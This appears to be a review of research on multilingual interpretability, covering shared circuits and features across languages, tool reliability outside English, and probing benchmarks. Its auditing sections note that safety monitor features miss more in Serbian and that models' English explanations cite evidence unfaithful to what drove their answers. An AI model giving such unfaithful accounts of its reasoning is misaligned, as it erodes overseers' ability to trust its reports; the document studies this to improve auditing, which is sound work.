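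The prompts resemble entries in a grammar book, and a model might handle those differently from ordinary sentences. In a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, the similarity between languages generally increased from early in training to step 300,000, so the model seems to develop shared circuitry gradually.

### English and Chinese, together and apart

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied two unrelated languages with different scripts. Their first task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 had found a circuit for this task in which some attention heads detect that a name occurs twice, others reduce attention to that name, and a final group copies the remaining name.

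The multilingual model BLOOM-560M ranked the right name above the wrong one in 100% of the English examples and 95% of the Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues took 50 examples in each language and counted how often each head made a large contribution. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72. To see how much similarity to expect from heads that are active in almost everything, they also compared the English task with an unrelated English task, which gave a correlation of 0.48. Patching then confirmed that most of the important heads had the same role in both languages.

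They also compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese-only model, a compressed version of CPM with the same architecture. GPT-2 preferred the right name 99.5% of the time and CPM 84.5%. Both had attention heads that detect the repeated name, reduce attention to it and copy the other name. They differed in some details. GPT-2 had heads that make the correct name less likely, while CPM had one that suppresses the repeated name. The models shared no training text, so the similarity can't come from learning both languages together.

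This is the most direct evidence that a mechanism known from English can arise independently in another language. But it comes from one pair of models, and the task is an easy case because copying a name depends little on the grammar of either language and the Chinese sentences were translations of the English templates.

The second task used a difference between the languages. English marks the past tense on the verb and Chinese doesn't, so the researchers had the model Qwen2-0.5B complete pairs such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked" in both languages. One group of heads, which promotes the verb from the first sentence, mattered in English and Chinese alike. Two other heads favoured past-tense forms and were often active only in English. Disabling the MLPs in the last four layers had very different effects:

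| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English: past form more probable than present form | 97.4 | 47.4 |
| English: correct verb is the top prediction | 58.1 | 17.7 |
| Chinese: correct verb is the top prediction | 25.1 | 24.2 |

The English preference fell to about chance, while the Chinese score hardly changed. The Chinese score started low, so it had less room to fall, but a drop proportional to the English one would have taken it to about 8%. Qwen therefore seems to use the same components in both languages to choose the verb, and extra ones to inflect it in English. A researcher who studied only the English circuit could not tell which components were shared and which were specific to English.

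### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for SAE features shared across languages. They compared Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. Their test sentences came from treebanks in those 23 languages.

For each language and concept, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a probe on activations from the middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential. The overlap between two languages' sets A and B is

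overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap in features between languages reached 50% for some concepts, which for two languages means that about 21 of the 32 features are the same. For comparison, different concepts, such as masculine and plural, shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, by a slightly different measure. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

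Brinkmann and colleagues next removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, and the performance of Llama 3's probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop.

These figures describe only the probes. To test the model itself, the researchers had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one shared feature to a multiple of its usual maximum. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other concepts. But for some concepts a single feature was often not enough, and some interventions produced nonsense. The researchers also had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translation.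 So the multilingual features do influence output, but the 61% is weak evidence of how strongly.

Llama 3 and Aya showed similar amounts of overlap despite being trained on very different text. A model trained mostly on English can evidently develop grammatical features that work in many languages. However, the SAEs were also trained mostly on English text, so they may have few features for distinctions that English lacks. This would make the models look more uniform than they are.

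### Whether multilingual models work through English

Representations that languages share might still be English in some sense, if the model converts other languages into English and back.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of their training text and Chinese 0.13%. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the activation at an earlier layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the prediction at layer k is

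p = softmax(Uhₖ)

where U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token. One task was to translate single words, such as French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese 花. Other tasks were to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers chose words whose Chinese and English versions were both single tokens, so that they could compare the two probabilities directly, and ran similar tests in German, French and Russian.

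In translation into Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases:

| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | No clear prediction |
| 41–70 | The English word is more probable |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word is more probable |

The logit lens could return "flower" from the middle layers even if the model doesn't translate into English first. Those layers might contain a representation of a flower that belongs to no language. The logit lens can only express that representation as a token, so it returns "flower" if the vector for that word is closest.

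Wendler and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They measured how closely the activations align with the output vocabulary, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The score stayed around 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30%. The logit lens therefore does not show most of what the middle layers contain. They conclude that the model works with concepts that are biased towards English, not with English words. The English phase was also weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and in Chinese it was almost absent. They suggest this is because all the Chinese words had their own tokens, while only 13% of the Russian ones did.

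Studying Llama 2 can't show whether English has this position because it dominates the training text or for some other reason. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead varied the share of English in the training text. They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. They trained another model on only those four languages. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so that differences between the models would reflect the training mixture.

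They then trained cross-layer transcoders on each model. A transcoder computes sparse features zₖ from the input to the MLP at layer k, and uses the features from that layer and all earlier ones to reconstruct the MLP's output m:

zₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ + bₖ)

m̂ⱼ = Σₖ≤ⱼ Dₖⱼzₖ + cⱼ

Because a feature can contribute directly to later layers, researchers can trace its effects through the model more easily than with a separate SAE for each layer. To see how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues counted how often it was active in each language. If p₁ to p₅ are the languages' shares of that activity, the score is

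H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 5

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so a shared space doesn't require English. The late layers contain features for particular languages that affect which language the model produces. When the researchers switched off one language's features and added another's, the right word in the new language rose in the ranking, though making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

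Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property, which slightly overstates their result. Their four-layer models didn't have the pattern, so it depends at least on depth. They also found that English still influences the shared space. As the share of English in the training text grew, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%.

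Wendler and colleagues measured whether middle-layer activations are closer to English words than to words in other languages, while Harrasse and colleagues measured whether the same features are active in several languages, so their findings can both be true of one model. Features were shared even in the model trained without English, so sharing doesn't depend on English, but models such as Llama 2 could still have an English bias. Running the logit lens on the models trained on each mixture would show how that bias grows with the share of English.

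### Why performance still differs by language

Models still do better in English, which is puzzling if languages share so much of the model. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, updated the transcoder to match, and compared each feature before and after. They assumed that the features that changed most had limited the model's performance in that language.

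The largest changes were in the last layers, where the model turns shared representations into words of a particular language. Features there became stronger and raised the probability of words in the target language. The researchers conclude that the shared middle layers mostly work, but that the output features for weaker languages are faint and poorly connected to those layers.

A second problem appeared in the early layers. Even with a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of text from each language, Arabic words often broke into small fragments, and the layers up to layer 3 recombined them. English words needed less of this, which left more of the network for other processing.

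The account of tokenization is convincing because the extra step is visible in the traced circuits. The account of the late layers needs a control, since further training might change those layers most in any language because they are closest to the output. Training the model further on English would show whether the pattern is specific to weaker languages, but English wasn't one of the three languages compared. The models are also tiny by current standards, although the rise and fall in multilingual features also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B.

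### Limits of arguments from sharing

Most of this evidence comes from languages with a lot of text. Brinkmann and colleagues used the 23 languages in Aya's training data, which include Japanese and Vietnamese but only one African language, Arabic. In the study by Gidi and colleagues, 20 of the 24 languages with agreement are Indo-European. The researchers started with 34 languages but dropped five, including Irish and Welsh, because too few prompts passed their filters. One filter removed every prompt that the model got wrong, which makes sense for studying how a model succeeds but means the study can't detect a shared circuit that fails in Welsh. Stańczak and colleagues found more sharing between languages with more training text, so it would be unwise to assume as much sharing for Yoruba.

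The studies also mostly cover phenomena that English has in some form, such as number, tense and the gender of pronouns. The result for "I" and "you" is an exception, but it shows a mechanism shared among other languages, so it doesn't help researchers who study only English. None of the studies traced a circuit for agreement with three nouns at once, as in Basque. Resck and colleagues point out that many circuit studies of multilingual models are case studies of specific tasks, so we can't infer from a handful of successes how often circuits are shared.

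Nearly all the sharing of components between languages is within a single model that learned those languages together. Because such a model has limited parameters, training favors reusing components across languages. A Finnish-only model has no English components to reuse. This matters little for understanding Llama or Qwen, which are multilingual, but a great deal for claims about language models in general.

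The evidence from separately trained models is thin and mixed. GPT-2 and CPM developed similar circuits for copying a name, and Mueller and colleagues found the same two patterns of agreement across the layers in monolingual and multilingual models. But Brinkmann and colleagues cite work by Ruzzetti and colleagues (2023) in which monolingual models were more alike when their languages were typologically similar, so English may be a weaker guide to distant languages. Models can also carry out the same step in different places, as Trott found even for copies of Pythia that differed only in their random seed. An English circuit may therefore suggest which steps to look for in a Finnish model, but not reliably where to find them.

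## Whether interpretability tools work as well outside English

Even if a model processes Serbian and English with the same components, a researcher could misread the Serbian results if the analysis tool works less well on Serbian. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing the survey by Resck and colleagues, that few studies test whether a finding keeps its meaning or causal role in another language.

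Four studies from 2026 tested the tools themselves, covering automatic feature labels, features thought to control translation, similarity scores between languages, and models' explanations of their own answers.

### Automatic labels for features

People who audit or steer a model often look up its features in Neuronpedia, a public directory. A language model writes the directory's labels, such as "Olympic athletes" or "diseases and conditions", based on the examples that activate each feature most strongly. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Sripad Karne tested whether these labels hold in other languages, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B and its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

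The test relies on an unusual property of Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters:

- *Pas je ujeo dečaka.*
- Пас је ујео дечака.

Both are the same sentence, "The dog bit the boy", and a simple program can convert one into the other without losing anything. If a feature responds to only one of them, the cause can't be meaning, grammar or word choice.

Karne took 300 sentences of news, travel and educational text in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and paired each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Claude wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest, usually by changing a few words.

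Karne first tested whether features respond to meaning at all, by listing the features active at the last token of each sentence and comparing the lists with the overlap measure that Brinkmann and colleagues used. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. For two lists of 22 features, a typical length in the middle of the model, this means about 12 shared features instead of 5. Two versions of a Serbian sentence that differed only in script had an overlap of 0.73.

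For the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose label described a topic. Such a feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it wasn't:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase (%) | Russian original (%) | Serbian, Latin (%) | Serbian, Cyrillic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
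| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian is about four times the English rate and twice the Russian rate. The feature selection favours English and Russian because every feature had already responded to the sentence in those two languages. Karne therefore treats the gaps as upper bounds. A useful check would be to select features by their response to Serbian and Russian, then count the misses in English.

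The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither was used in the selection. The features miss both scripts equally often at first, but by layer 53 they miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). Karne suggests that this reflects the training data. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of about 0.2%, and Serbian text online is more often in Latin script. The order fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by varying the training data, as Harrasse and colleagues did with the share of English.

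The individual misses are harder to interpret. Karne examined 60 of the Serbian misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept appeared in only 58% of the missed sentences, even counting partial matches. A feature labelled "mice" clearly failed when it was inactive on a Cyrillic sentence about diabetic mice. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was inactive on a sentence about prisoners' demands, but that isn't a clear failure because the label doesn't fit the sentence. It is more puzzling that the feature responded to the English version.

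In about four out of ten misses, the label was already incomplete before the language changed. We can't tell from this how much of the gap between English and Serbian is real, because the hand check included no English misses.

The miss rate also measures features more directly than it measures labels. Labels are used only to select features for the test, and the results were nearly the same when Karne dropped that filter. A feature that fails this test might be accurately labeled "Olympic athletes, mostly in English and Russian", but the existing label doesn't mention that limit.

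Even in the table's worst case, the features were active on about 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences, compared with 4% of unrelated ones, so they still track the topic, but less reliably. The test looked only at the last token, so a feature that was inactive there could have been active earlier in the sentence. A more general feature could also have taken its place. The pattern recurred in two smaller Gemma 3 models, but Karne didn't test the labels on other model families. Serbian is closely related to Russian, so the miss rates could be quite different for a language like Thai or Yoruba.

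### Features that recur across languages

A feature that is active in many languages may still have little effect on what the model does. In *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues identified SAE features in Gemma 2 that seem to start translation. Strengthening these features improved translations, and switching them off made translations worse. But all the prompts were in English, and the model always translated from English.

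Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 2 2B with other languages, and then on Gemma 3 4B. It has three steps:

- Run the model on translation examples and keep the features that are active in more than 60% of cases at key positions, such as the name of the target language. Of these, keep the 50 strongest for each position.
- Switch off each feature in turn and see how the model's activations change. Keep the feature if the changes lie almost entirely along one direction.
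- Double the feature's activation, or set it to zero, while the model translates 862 new examples. Measure the change in COMET, an automatic score for translation quality.

They ran the first two steps in four settings, which varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instruction. In Gemma 2, the settings produced 42, 53, 83 and 59 features, of which 22 appeared in all four. Gemma 3 also had 22 features that appeared in all four. This overlap might suggest that the models have about two dozen translation features that work in any language.

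The third step doesn't support this. Here are four of the 22 features in Gemma 2. The first number in each cell is the change in COMET when the feature is doubled, and the second is the change when it is off:

| Feature | English to Chinese, English prompt | Chinese to English, Chinese prompt | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese prompt | Chinese to Japanese, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, no. 5717 | +4.61 / −5.85 | +2.33 / −0.49 | +5.22 / −3.96 | +3.66 / −4.79 |
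| Layer 24, no. 8119 | +1.80 / −3.07 | −1.13 / +0.84 | +1.01 / −1.89 | +0.91 / −1.44 |
| Layer 25, no. 14186 | +1.67 / −9.12 | −5.73 / +1.61 | −3.62 / −5.72 | −1.28 / −7.59 |
| Layer 8, no. 2024 | −0.14 / +0.41 | −0.10 / +0.56 | −0.62 / +0.63 | −0.08 / +0.28 |

Most of the 22 features behave like the last one, with small effects that are often the opposite of what was expected. Only the feature in layer 10 helps when doubled and hurts when turned off in all four settings.

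The first column shows roughly what a researcher working only from English would have seen. Counting only changes of at least one point, three features in that column look like translation features. For two of them, both effects reverse when the model translates from Chinese into English. The layer 24 feature works as expected whenever the target is Chinese or Japanese, so it may have more to do with producing a language other than English than with translating. An English-only causal test would have found the right feature, but also two false positives.

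Nguyen and colleagues then tested the best feature from each model in 23 settings, covering English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling feature 5717 improved translation in all 23 settings, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and switching it off made translation worse in all of them. In Gemma 3, doubling feature 2456 in layer 20 significantly improved translation in 19 settings, and switching it off significantly worsened it in 22.

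The feature seems to affect whether the model translates at all. When Gemma 2 was asked to translate English into Chinese, 35.6% of its outputs weren't recognisably Chinese. Doubling the feature cut this to 21.9%, and switching it off raised it to 52.9%. In one example with the feature off, the model summarised a news passage in English instead of translating it. Doubling the feature had no consistent effect on summarisation or on finding names in text, so it doesn't improve the model's work in other languages generally.

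The claim that only one feature per model transfers is weaker for Gemma 3. Six of its other 21 features also improved translation when doubled and worsened it when turned off in all four settings, though their effects were mostly smaller. Turning off another feature, in layer 12, lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points in every setting, a larger and equally consistent effect. But doubling that feature also worsened translation, so it doesn't work like a switch for translation. The features may also work in combination, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't test.

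Any study of SAE features has another blind spot. An SAE's reconstruction ĥ never matches the activation h exactly, and as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, changing features can't affect whatever is in the remainder h − ĥ. The paper measures the quality of the reconstruction as

fidelity = 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

If fidelity is lower for Arabic than for English, this kind of analysis misses more of what the model does with Arabic. Researchers can calculate fidelity for each language from activations they already have.

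### Measures of similarity between languages

Other claims about multilingual models depend on a score for how similar their activations are across languages. Many such scores involve cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Cosine similarity can make unrelated sentences look almost identical when activations are anisotropic, meaning that they are concentrated in a few directions instead of spread out evenly. Suppose activations consist of three numbers, and the average over many sentences is (10, 0, 0). A sentence about a dog has the activation (10, 1, 0) and one about tax law has (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, because of the 10, which every sentence has. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0,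 1), which have a similarity of 0.

If a French translation of the dog sentence has the activation (10, 0.9, 0.1), its similarity to the original is 0.9999, only about 0.01 higher than that of an unrelated sentence.

Real models can be just as extreme. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. In the layers where languages seemed to share most, the average similarity of two random activations was between 0.86 and 0.99.

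They used 1,012 sentences in ten languages to compare four scores of cross-language sharing:

- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in another.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) measures whether each neuron responds similarly to a sentence and its translation.
- GMM dominance, which uses a Gaussian mixture model, treats each language's activations as a cloud of points. It counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
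- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) finds the five nearest neighbours of each token and measures how many other languages they come from.

Nobody knows how much the models actually share between languages, so Holmström and colleagues checked the scores against test results. They trained each model further on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages, where a model that shares more should benefit more from the English training. They then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the test results, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order.

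| Score | Rank correlation | Tasks with a significant correlation | Significant within model families? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.14 | 0 of 5 | No |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 2 of 5 | No |
| ANC | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | No |
| ILO | 0.90 | 5 of 5 | Yes |

CKA failed because it barely distinguishes between models. OPT-6.7B, which learned from mostly English text, scored 0.58, and the highly multilingual Qwen3-8B scored 0.63.

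GMM dominance failed in a more misleading way, making languages look thoroughly mixed because it had discarded the information that distinguishes them. To simplify the data, the method first keeps only enough directions to cover 98% of the variation. In the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and most of the BLOOM models, it kept just two directions, out of as many as 5,120. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of the text. In layers with high GMM dominance scores, the probes did no better than chance on the two directions the method kept, but were 96–99% accurate on those it discarded.

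It was also wrong in the opposite direction: XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, scored 0.03, the same as OPT-6.7B, although it did much better on the tasks after the English training (an average of 0.55, compared with 0.41). XGLM-4.5B's activations vary in thousands of directions, so there is no small set of directions in which the clouds could overlap.

Holmström and colleagues blame anisotropy for CKA's failure too, arguing that the direction shared by all activations inflates the score. This explanation is less convincing, because their version of CKA first subtracts the average activation, which removes any shared offset like the 10 in the example. A few directions with very large variance could still dominate the score, but they don't test that separately.

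ILO is more robust because it depends on which activations are closest, not on how high the similarity is. In the example above, the French translation is still the nearest neighbour of the dog sentence. Subtracting the average changed the models' ILO scores by at most 0.010 when the researchers calculated ILO from single tokens, but by up to 0.127 when they used whole-sentence averages.

ILO can be unreliable for an individual model despite the high correlation across 21 models. XGLM-7.5B has the lowest ILO in its family (0.24) but the best average result after the English training. The correlation also falls to 0.78 without the OPT models, which are at the bottom on both measures. All ten languages have plenty of text, and all the models are causal, so the ranking of the scores might be different for Yoruba or for mBERT.

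None of this means that anisotropy harms the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 did best in other languages, and they are among the most anisotropic.

### Explanations written in English

The simplest way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it for an explanation. When users write in Hindi, system reviewers who read English will probably ask for the explanation in English.

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's explanations change with the language it is asked to write them in. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, checking a claim against a source, and detecting hate speech. The inputs were in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The model had to give a label, copy one to three passages from the input as evidence, and write a short explanation. For each non-English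 input, the researchers asked for the explanation once in the language of the input and once in English, but the evidence always stayed in the original language.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer, and plausible if it merely convinces people. To measure faithfulness, the researchers ran the model again on altered inputs. If f(x) is the label for input x and E is the evidence, then over N inputs

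comprehensiveness = (1/N) · number of inputs where f(x without E) ≠ f(x)

sufficiency = (1/N) · number of inputs where f(E alone) = f(x)

High comprehensiveness means the model usually needs the evidence to reach its answer, and high sufficiency means the evidence is usually enough by itself.

In one Hindi example, the model had to decide whether "It was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house" implies "She used an umbrella because of the rain". Its Hindi explanation cited both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and hiding both phrases changed its answer. Its English explanation cited only "it was raining", and hiding that phrase did not change its answer.

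These are Qwen's results for checking claims. The first number in each cell is for explanations in the input language and the second for explanations in English:

| Input language | Comprehensiveness (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.1 / 50.0 | 12.4 / 38.9 | 75.4 / 74.9 |
| Hindi | 57.9 / 10.1 | 33.4 / 61.2 | 74.1 / 73.5 |
| Arabic | 63.4 / 24.0 | 29.8 / 52.4 | 74.8 / 74.2 |
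| Bengali | 35.6 / 17.2 | 48.7 / 61.2 | 72.3 / 71.8 |

When explanations were in English, one model's comprehensiveness on Hindi claims fell by a factor of 5.7, while its accuracy barely changed. This was the largest drop in the study. The median drop across all 24 combinations of task, language and model was a factor of only about 1.2, and Llama's comprehensiveness on the same Hindi claims fell from 24.7% to 19.9%. But comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations, significantly in 19, and sufficiency rose in all 24.

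The explanation's language affects the evidence, even though the model writes the evidence first. The instruction to explain in English is in the prompt from the start, so it can influence everything the model writes. Rewording the prompt or having the model write the explanation before the evidence made little difference.

The model might quote less text when it has to explain itself in English, which would lower comprehensiveness but should also lower sufficiency. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the model picks evidence that makes a good summary instead of the evidence it relied on. The measures don't quite establish this, because hiding one of two clues that each support the answer won't change the label, even if the model used the hidden clue. In the umbrella example, the second sentence still mentions the rain after the first mention is hidden.

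Explanations in English can also look better than they are. In the two tasks other than hate speech, the evidence cited in English explanations overlapped more with passages chosen by people in 12 of 16 combinations, and human raters tended to find explanations with more overlap more convincing. For hate speech, the overlap rose in only 4 of 8 combinations. In one Chinese example, the model's English explanation left out the slur and cited only the general hostility around it.

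All non-English inputs were machine translations of English datasets. Bilingual annotators found that 86–92% of a sample fully preserved the meaning. Both kinds of explanation used the same inputs, so poor translation can't easily explain the difference between them. The size of the drop could still differ for text originally written in Hindi. The test also covers only the quoted evidence, not the written explanation.

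### Consequences for auditing

Suppose an auditor uses a feature labelled "violent content" to monitor a model that people use in Serbian, and the feature is inactive. This would be fairly good evidence that an English text isn't violent, but it is weaker evidence for text in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne's miss rates don't show how much weaker, because the test sentences came from ordinary news, travel and educational text. To measure the difference, the auditor can collect Serbian sentences that describe violence, translate them into English, and compare how often the feature misses them in each language. The English baseline is necessary because no feature is perfectly reliable in English either. The test should cover every script in which users write.

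Steering needs a further check, because a feature can be active in every language without controlling the model's behaviour. An auditor who plans to suppress a behaviour by changing a feature has to test that change in each language. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier evidence that a direction controlling refusals transfers between languages, so an intervention found in English may well work in other languages. But in their own results, two features that looked right in English had the opposite effect in another setting.

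Skipping these tests because a model has a high score for sharing between languages would be risky. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting any such score with the average similarity of random activations and the number of directions needed to cover most of the variation. If two directions are enough, a method that discards the rest may have discarded the differences between languages. Even ILO predicts only how well a model's performance on ordinary tasks, such as reading comprehension, carries over between languages. None of these studies tested whether it predicts that a safety measure will carry over.

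Banerjee and colleagues advise auditing explanations in the language of the input and treating English versions as summaries. This is difficult for a reviewer who can't read Hindi. An obvious solution is to translate the Hindi explanation afterwards, so that the model still chooses its evidence under the Hindi instruction, but the study didn't test this. The reviewer can also calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency without knowing Hindi, because both require only hiding the quoted passages and checking whether the label changes.

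## Ways of bringing more languages into the analysis

To check whether a finding from English holds in Hindi or Finnish, a researcher needs sentences with annotated grammar. Linguists have annotated many for the Universal Dependencies treebanks, and researchers have been turning these into probing tasks and minimal pairs. A program can now do this conversion for a hundred languages at once. It is harder to make sure the tests are sound and cover what is distinctive about each language.

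### Probing tasks from treebanks

A treebank already contains most of what a probing task needs. This is roughly how the English one records a short sentence:

| Word | Part of speech | Depends on | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| That | pronoun | stopped | singular, demonstrative |
| too | adverb | stopped | none |
| was | auxiliary | stopped | indicative, singular, third person, past, finite |
| stopped | verb | nothing (root) | past, participle, passive |

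Serikov and colleagues wrote a converter that goes through each treebank one grammatical category at a time. For tense, it collects every sentence containing a word with a tense and labels the sentence with that tense. If several words have one, it uses the tense of the word closest to the root of the syntax tree. For example, in "That too was stopped", both "was" and "stopped" have a tense, and the sentence gets the label "past".

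The converter took eight hours on 96 processors to produce 1,927 tasks in 104 languages, and probing took another ten hours on one graphics card. The method scales well because nobody has to know any of the languages, but this also means mistakes can go unnoticed. For example, the paper's list of languages classes K'iche', a Mayan language, as Indo-European.

A more serious problem is that the label describes one word, while the probe receives a single vector for the whole sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", one noun is plural and the other singular, so the probe has to learn which noun the label refers to. A low score could mean that the model doesn't encode number, or only that the sentence vector blends the two nouns.

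Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, avoided this by giving the probe the vector for one chosen word. Each task combines a language, a part of speech and a category, such as the tense of English verbs. In "I read your letter yesterday", the probe receives the vector for "read" and should predict "past". It can only do this if the vector carries information from the rest of the sentence.

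The data also has to meet stricter rules. Each task has 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples, and no target word appears in both, so a probe can't succeed by memorising words. The most common answer can be at most three times as frequent as the rarest. Many treebanks are too small to meet these requirements. The final set has 247 tasks in 42 languages and covers only case, gender, number and tense.

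On average, probes reached 90.4% accuracy on mBERT and 91.8% on XLM-R. A small network that read the sentences letter by letter, and had learned only from the probing data, reached 85.0%. Pretraining therefore added about five to seven points on average, but much more for some categories:

| Task | mBERT (%) | XLM-R (%) | Untrained baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of verbs | 95.8 | 97.0 | 95.1 |
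| Tense of verbs | 91.7 | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Gender of nouns | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.9 |
| Case of nouns | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 |

The two categories with the largest gains from pretraining don't exist in English nouns. English supplies only 2 of the 247 tasks, compared with 13 for Russian and 12 for Icelandic, so an English-only version of this study would have missed most of what pretraining contributes.

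For an earlier suite, described in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe*, Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) used sentences from Wikipedia instead of treebanks because they wanted 120,000 per task. They annotated the grammar with a parser trained on Universal Dependencies. The suite covered nine tasks in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They dropped Arabic because its Wikipedia was too small for some of the tasks.

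The tasks came from an English suite, and not all of them suit other languages. One requires the probe to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. A swap usually ruins an English sentence, but swapping the last two words of *Sobaka ukusila mal'chika* ("The dog bit the boy") gives *Sobaka mal'chika ukusila*, which is good Russian. The models scored only 53–58% on this task in every language, so the results can't show how much this difference mattered.

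Ravishankar and colleagues studied sentence encoders rather than multilingual transformers. They trained encoders on English, then trained encoders for the other languages to give translations similar vectors. With one type of encoder, accuracy at identifying whether the subject was singular or plural was 70% in English, 76% in French and 60% in Russian. Russian verbs often show the subject's number, which should have made the task easier. The researchers suspect that the Russian word vectors, which they had to align with the English ones, lowered the accuracy.

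The results of the 104-language study are similarly hard to explain. Serikov and colleagues conclude that mBERT may favour categories typical of western European languages, because its worst results include Wolof noun classes and Hebrew verb patterns. But the model's ten best categories include the person of the absolutive noun, which Basque verbs mark and English verbs don't, and the consonant changes at the start of Welsh words. Nearly all the Welsh examples have the same answer, so a high score is easy to get, and a category with many possible values, such as noun class, is harder to guess than one with two. The study would need to compare each score with chance to support a claim about European grammar.

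### Translated minimal pairs

BLiMP has been the default English benchmark of minimal pairs since 2020, and the quickest way to get an equivalent for another language is to translate it. Xiang and colleagues did this for Chinese in 2021. Their benchmark, CLiMP, has 16,000 pairs of 16 kinds, which a program generated from templates and a translation of BLiMP's vocabulary.

Song, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *SLING*, found that many of the pairs don't work. They looked at the first 50 for the *ba* construction, which moves the object in front of the verb. One pair contrasts these sentences:

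- 吴宇涛把图书馆调查了。 ("Wu investigated the library.")
- 吴宇涛被图书馆调查了。 ("Wu was investigated by the library.")

CLiMP treats the second as ungrammatical, but it is a good sentence. At least nine of the 50 pairs had this fault. Six others had their labels reversed, and four were nonsense. A model that knew Chinese perfectly, and picked at random when neither sentence was better, would get the 31 sound pairs right, the six reversed ones wrong and about half of the other 13 right, and so score around 75%. The CLiMP paper had concluded that models handle this construction badly.

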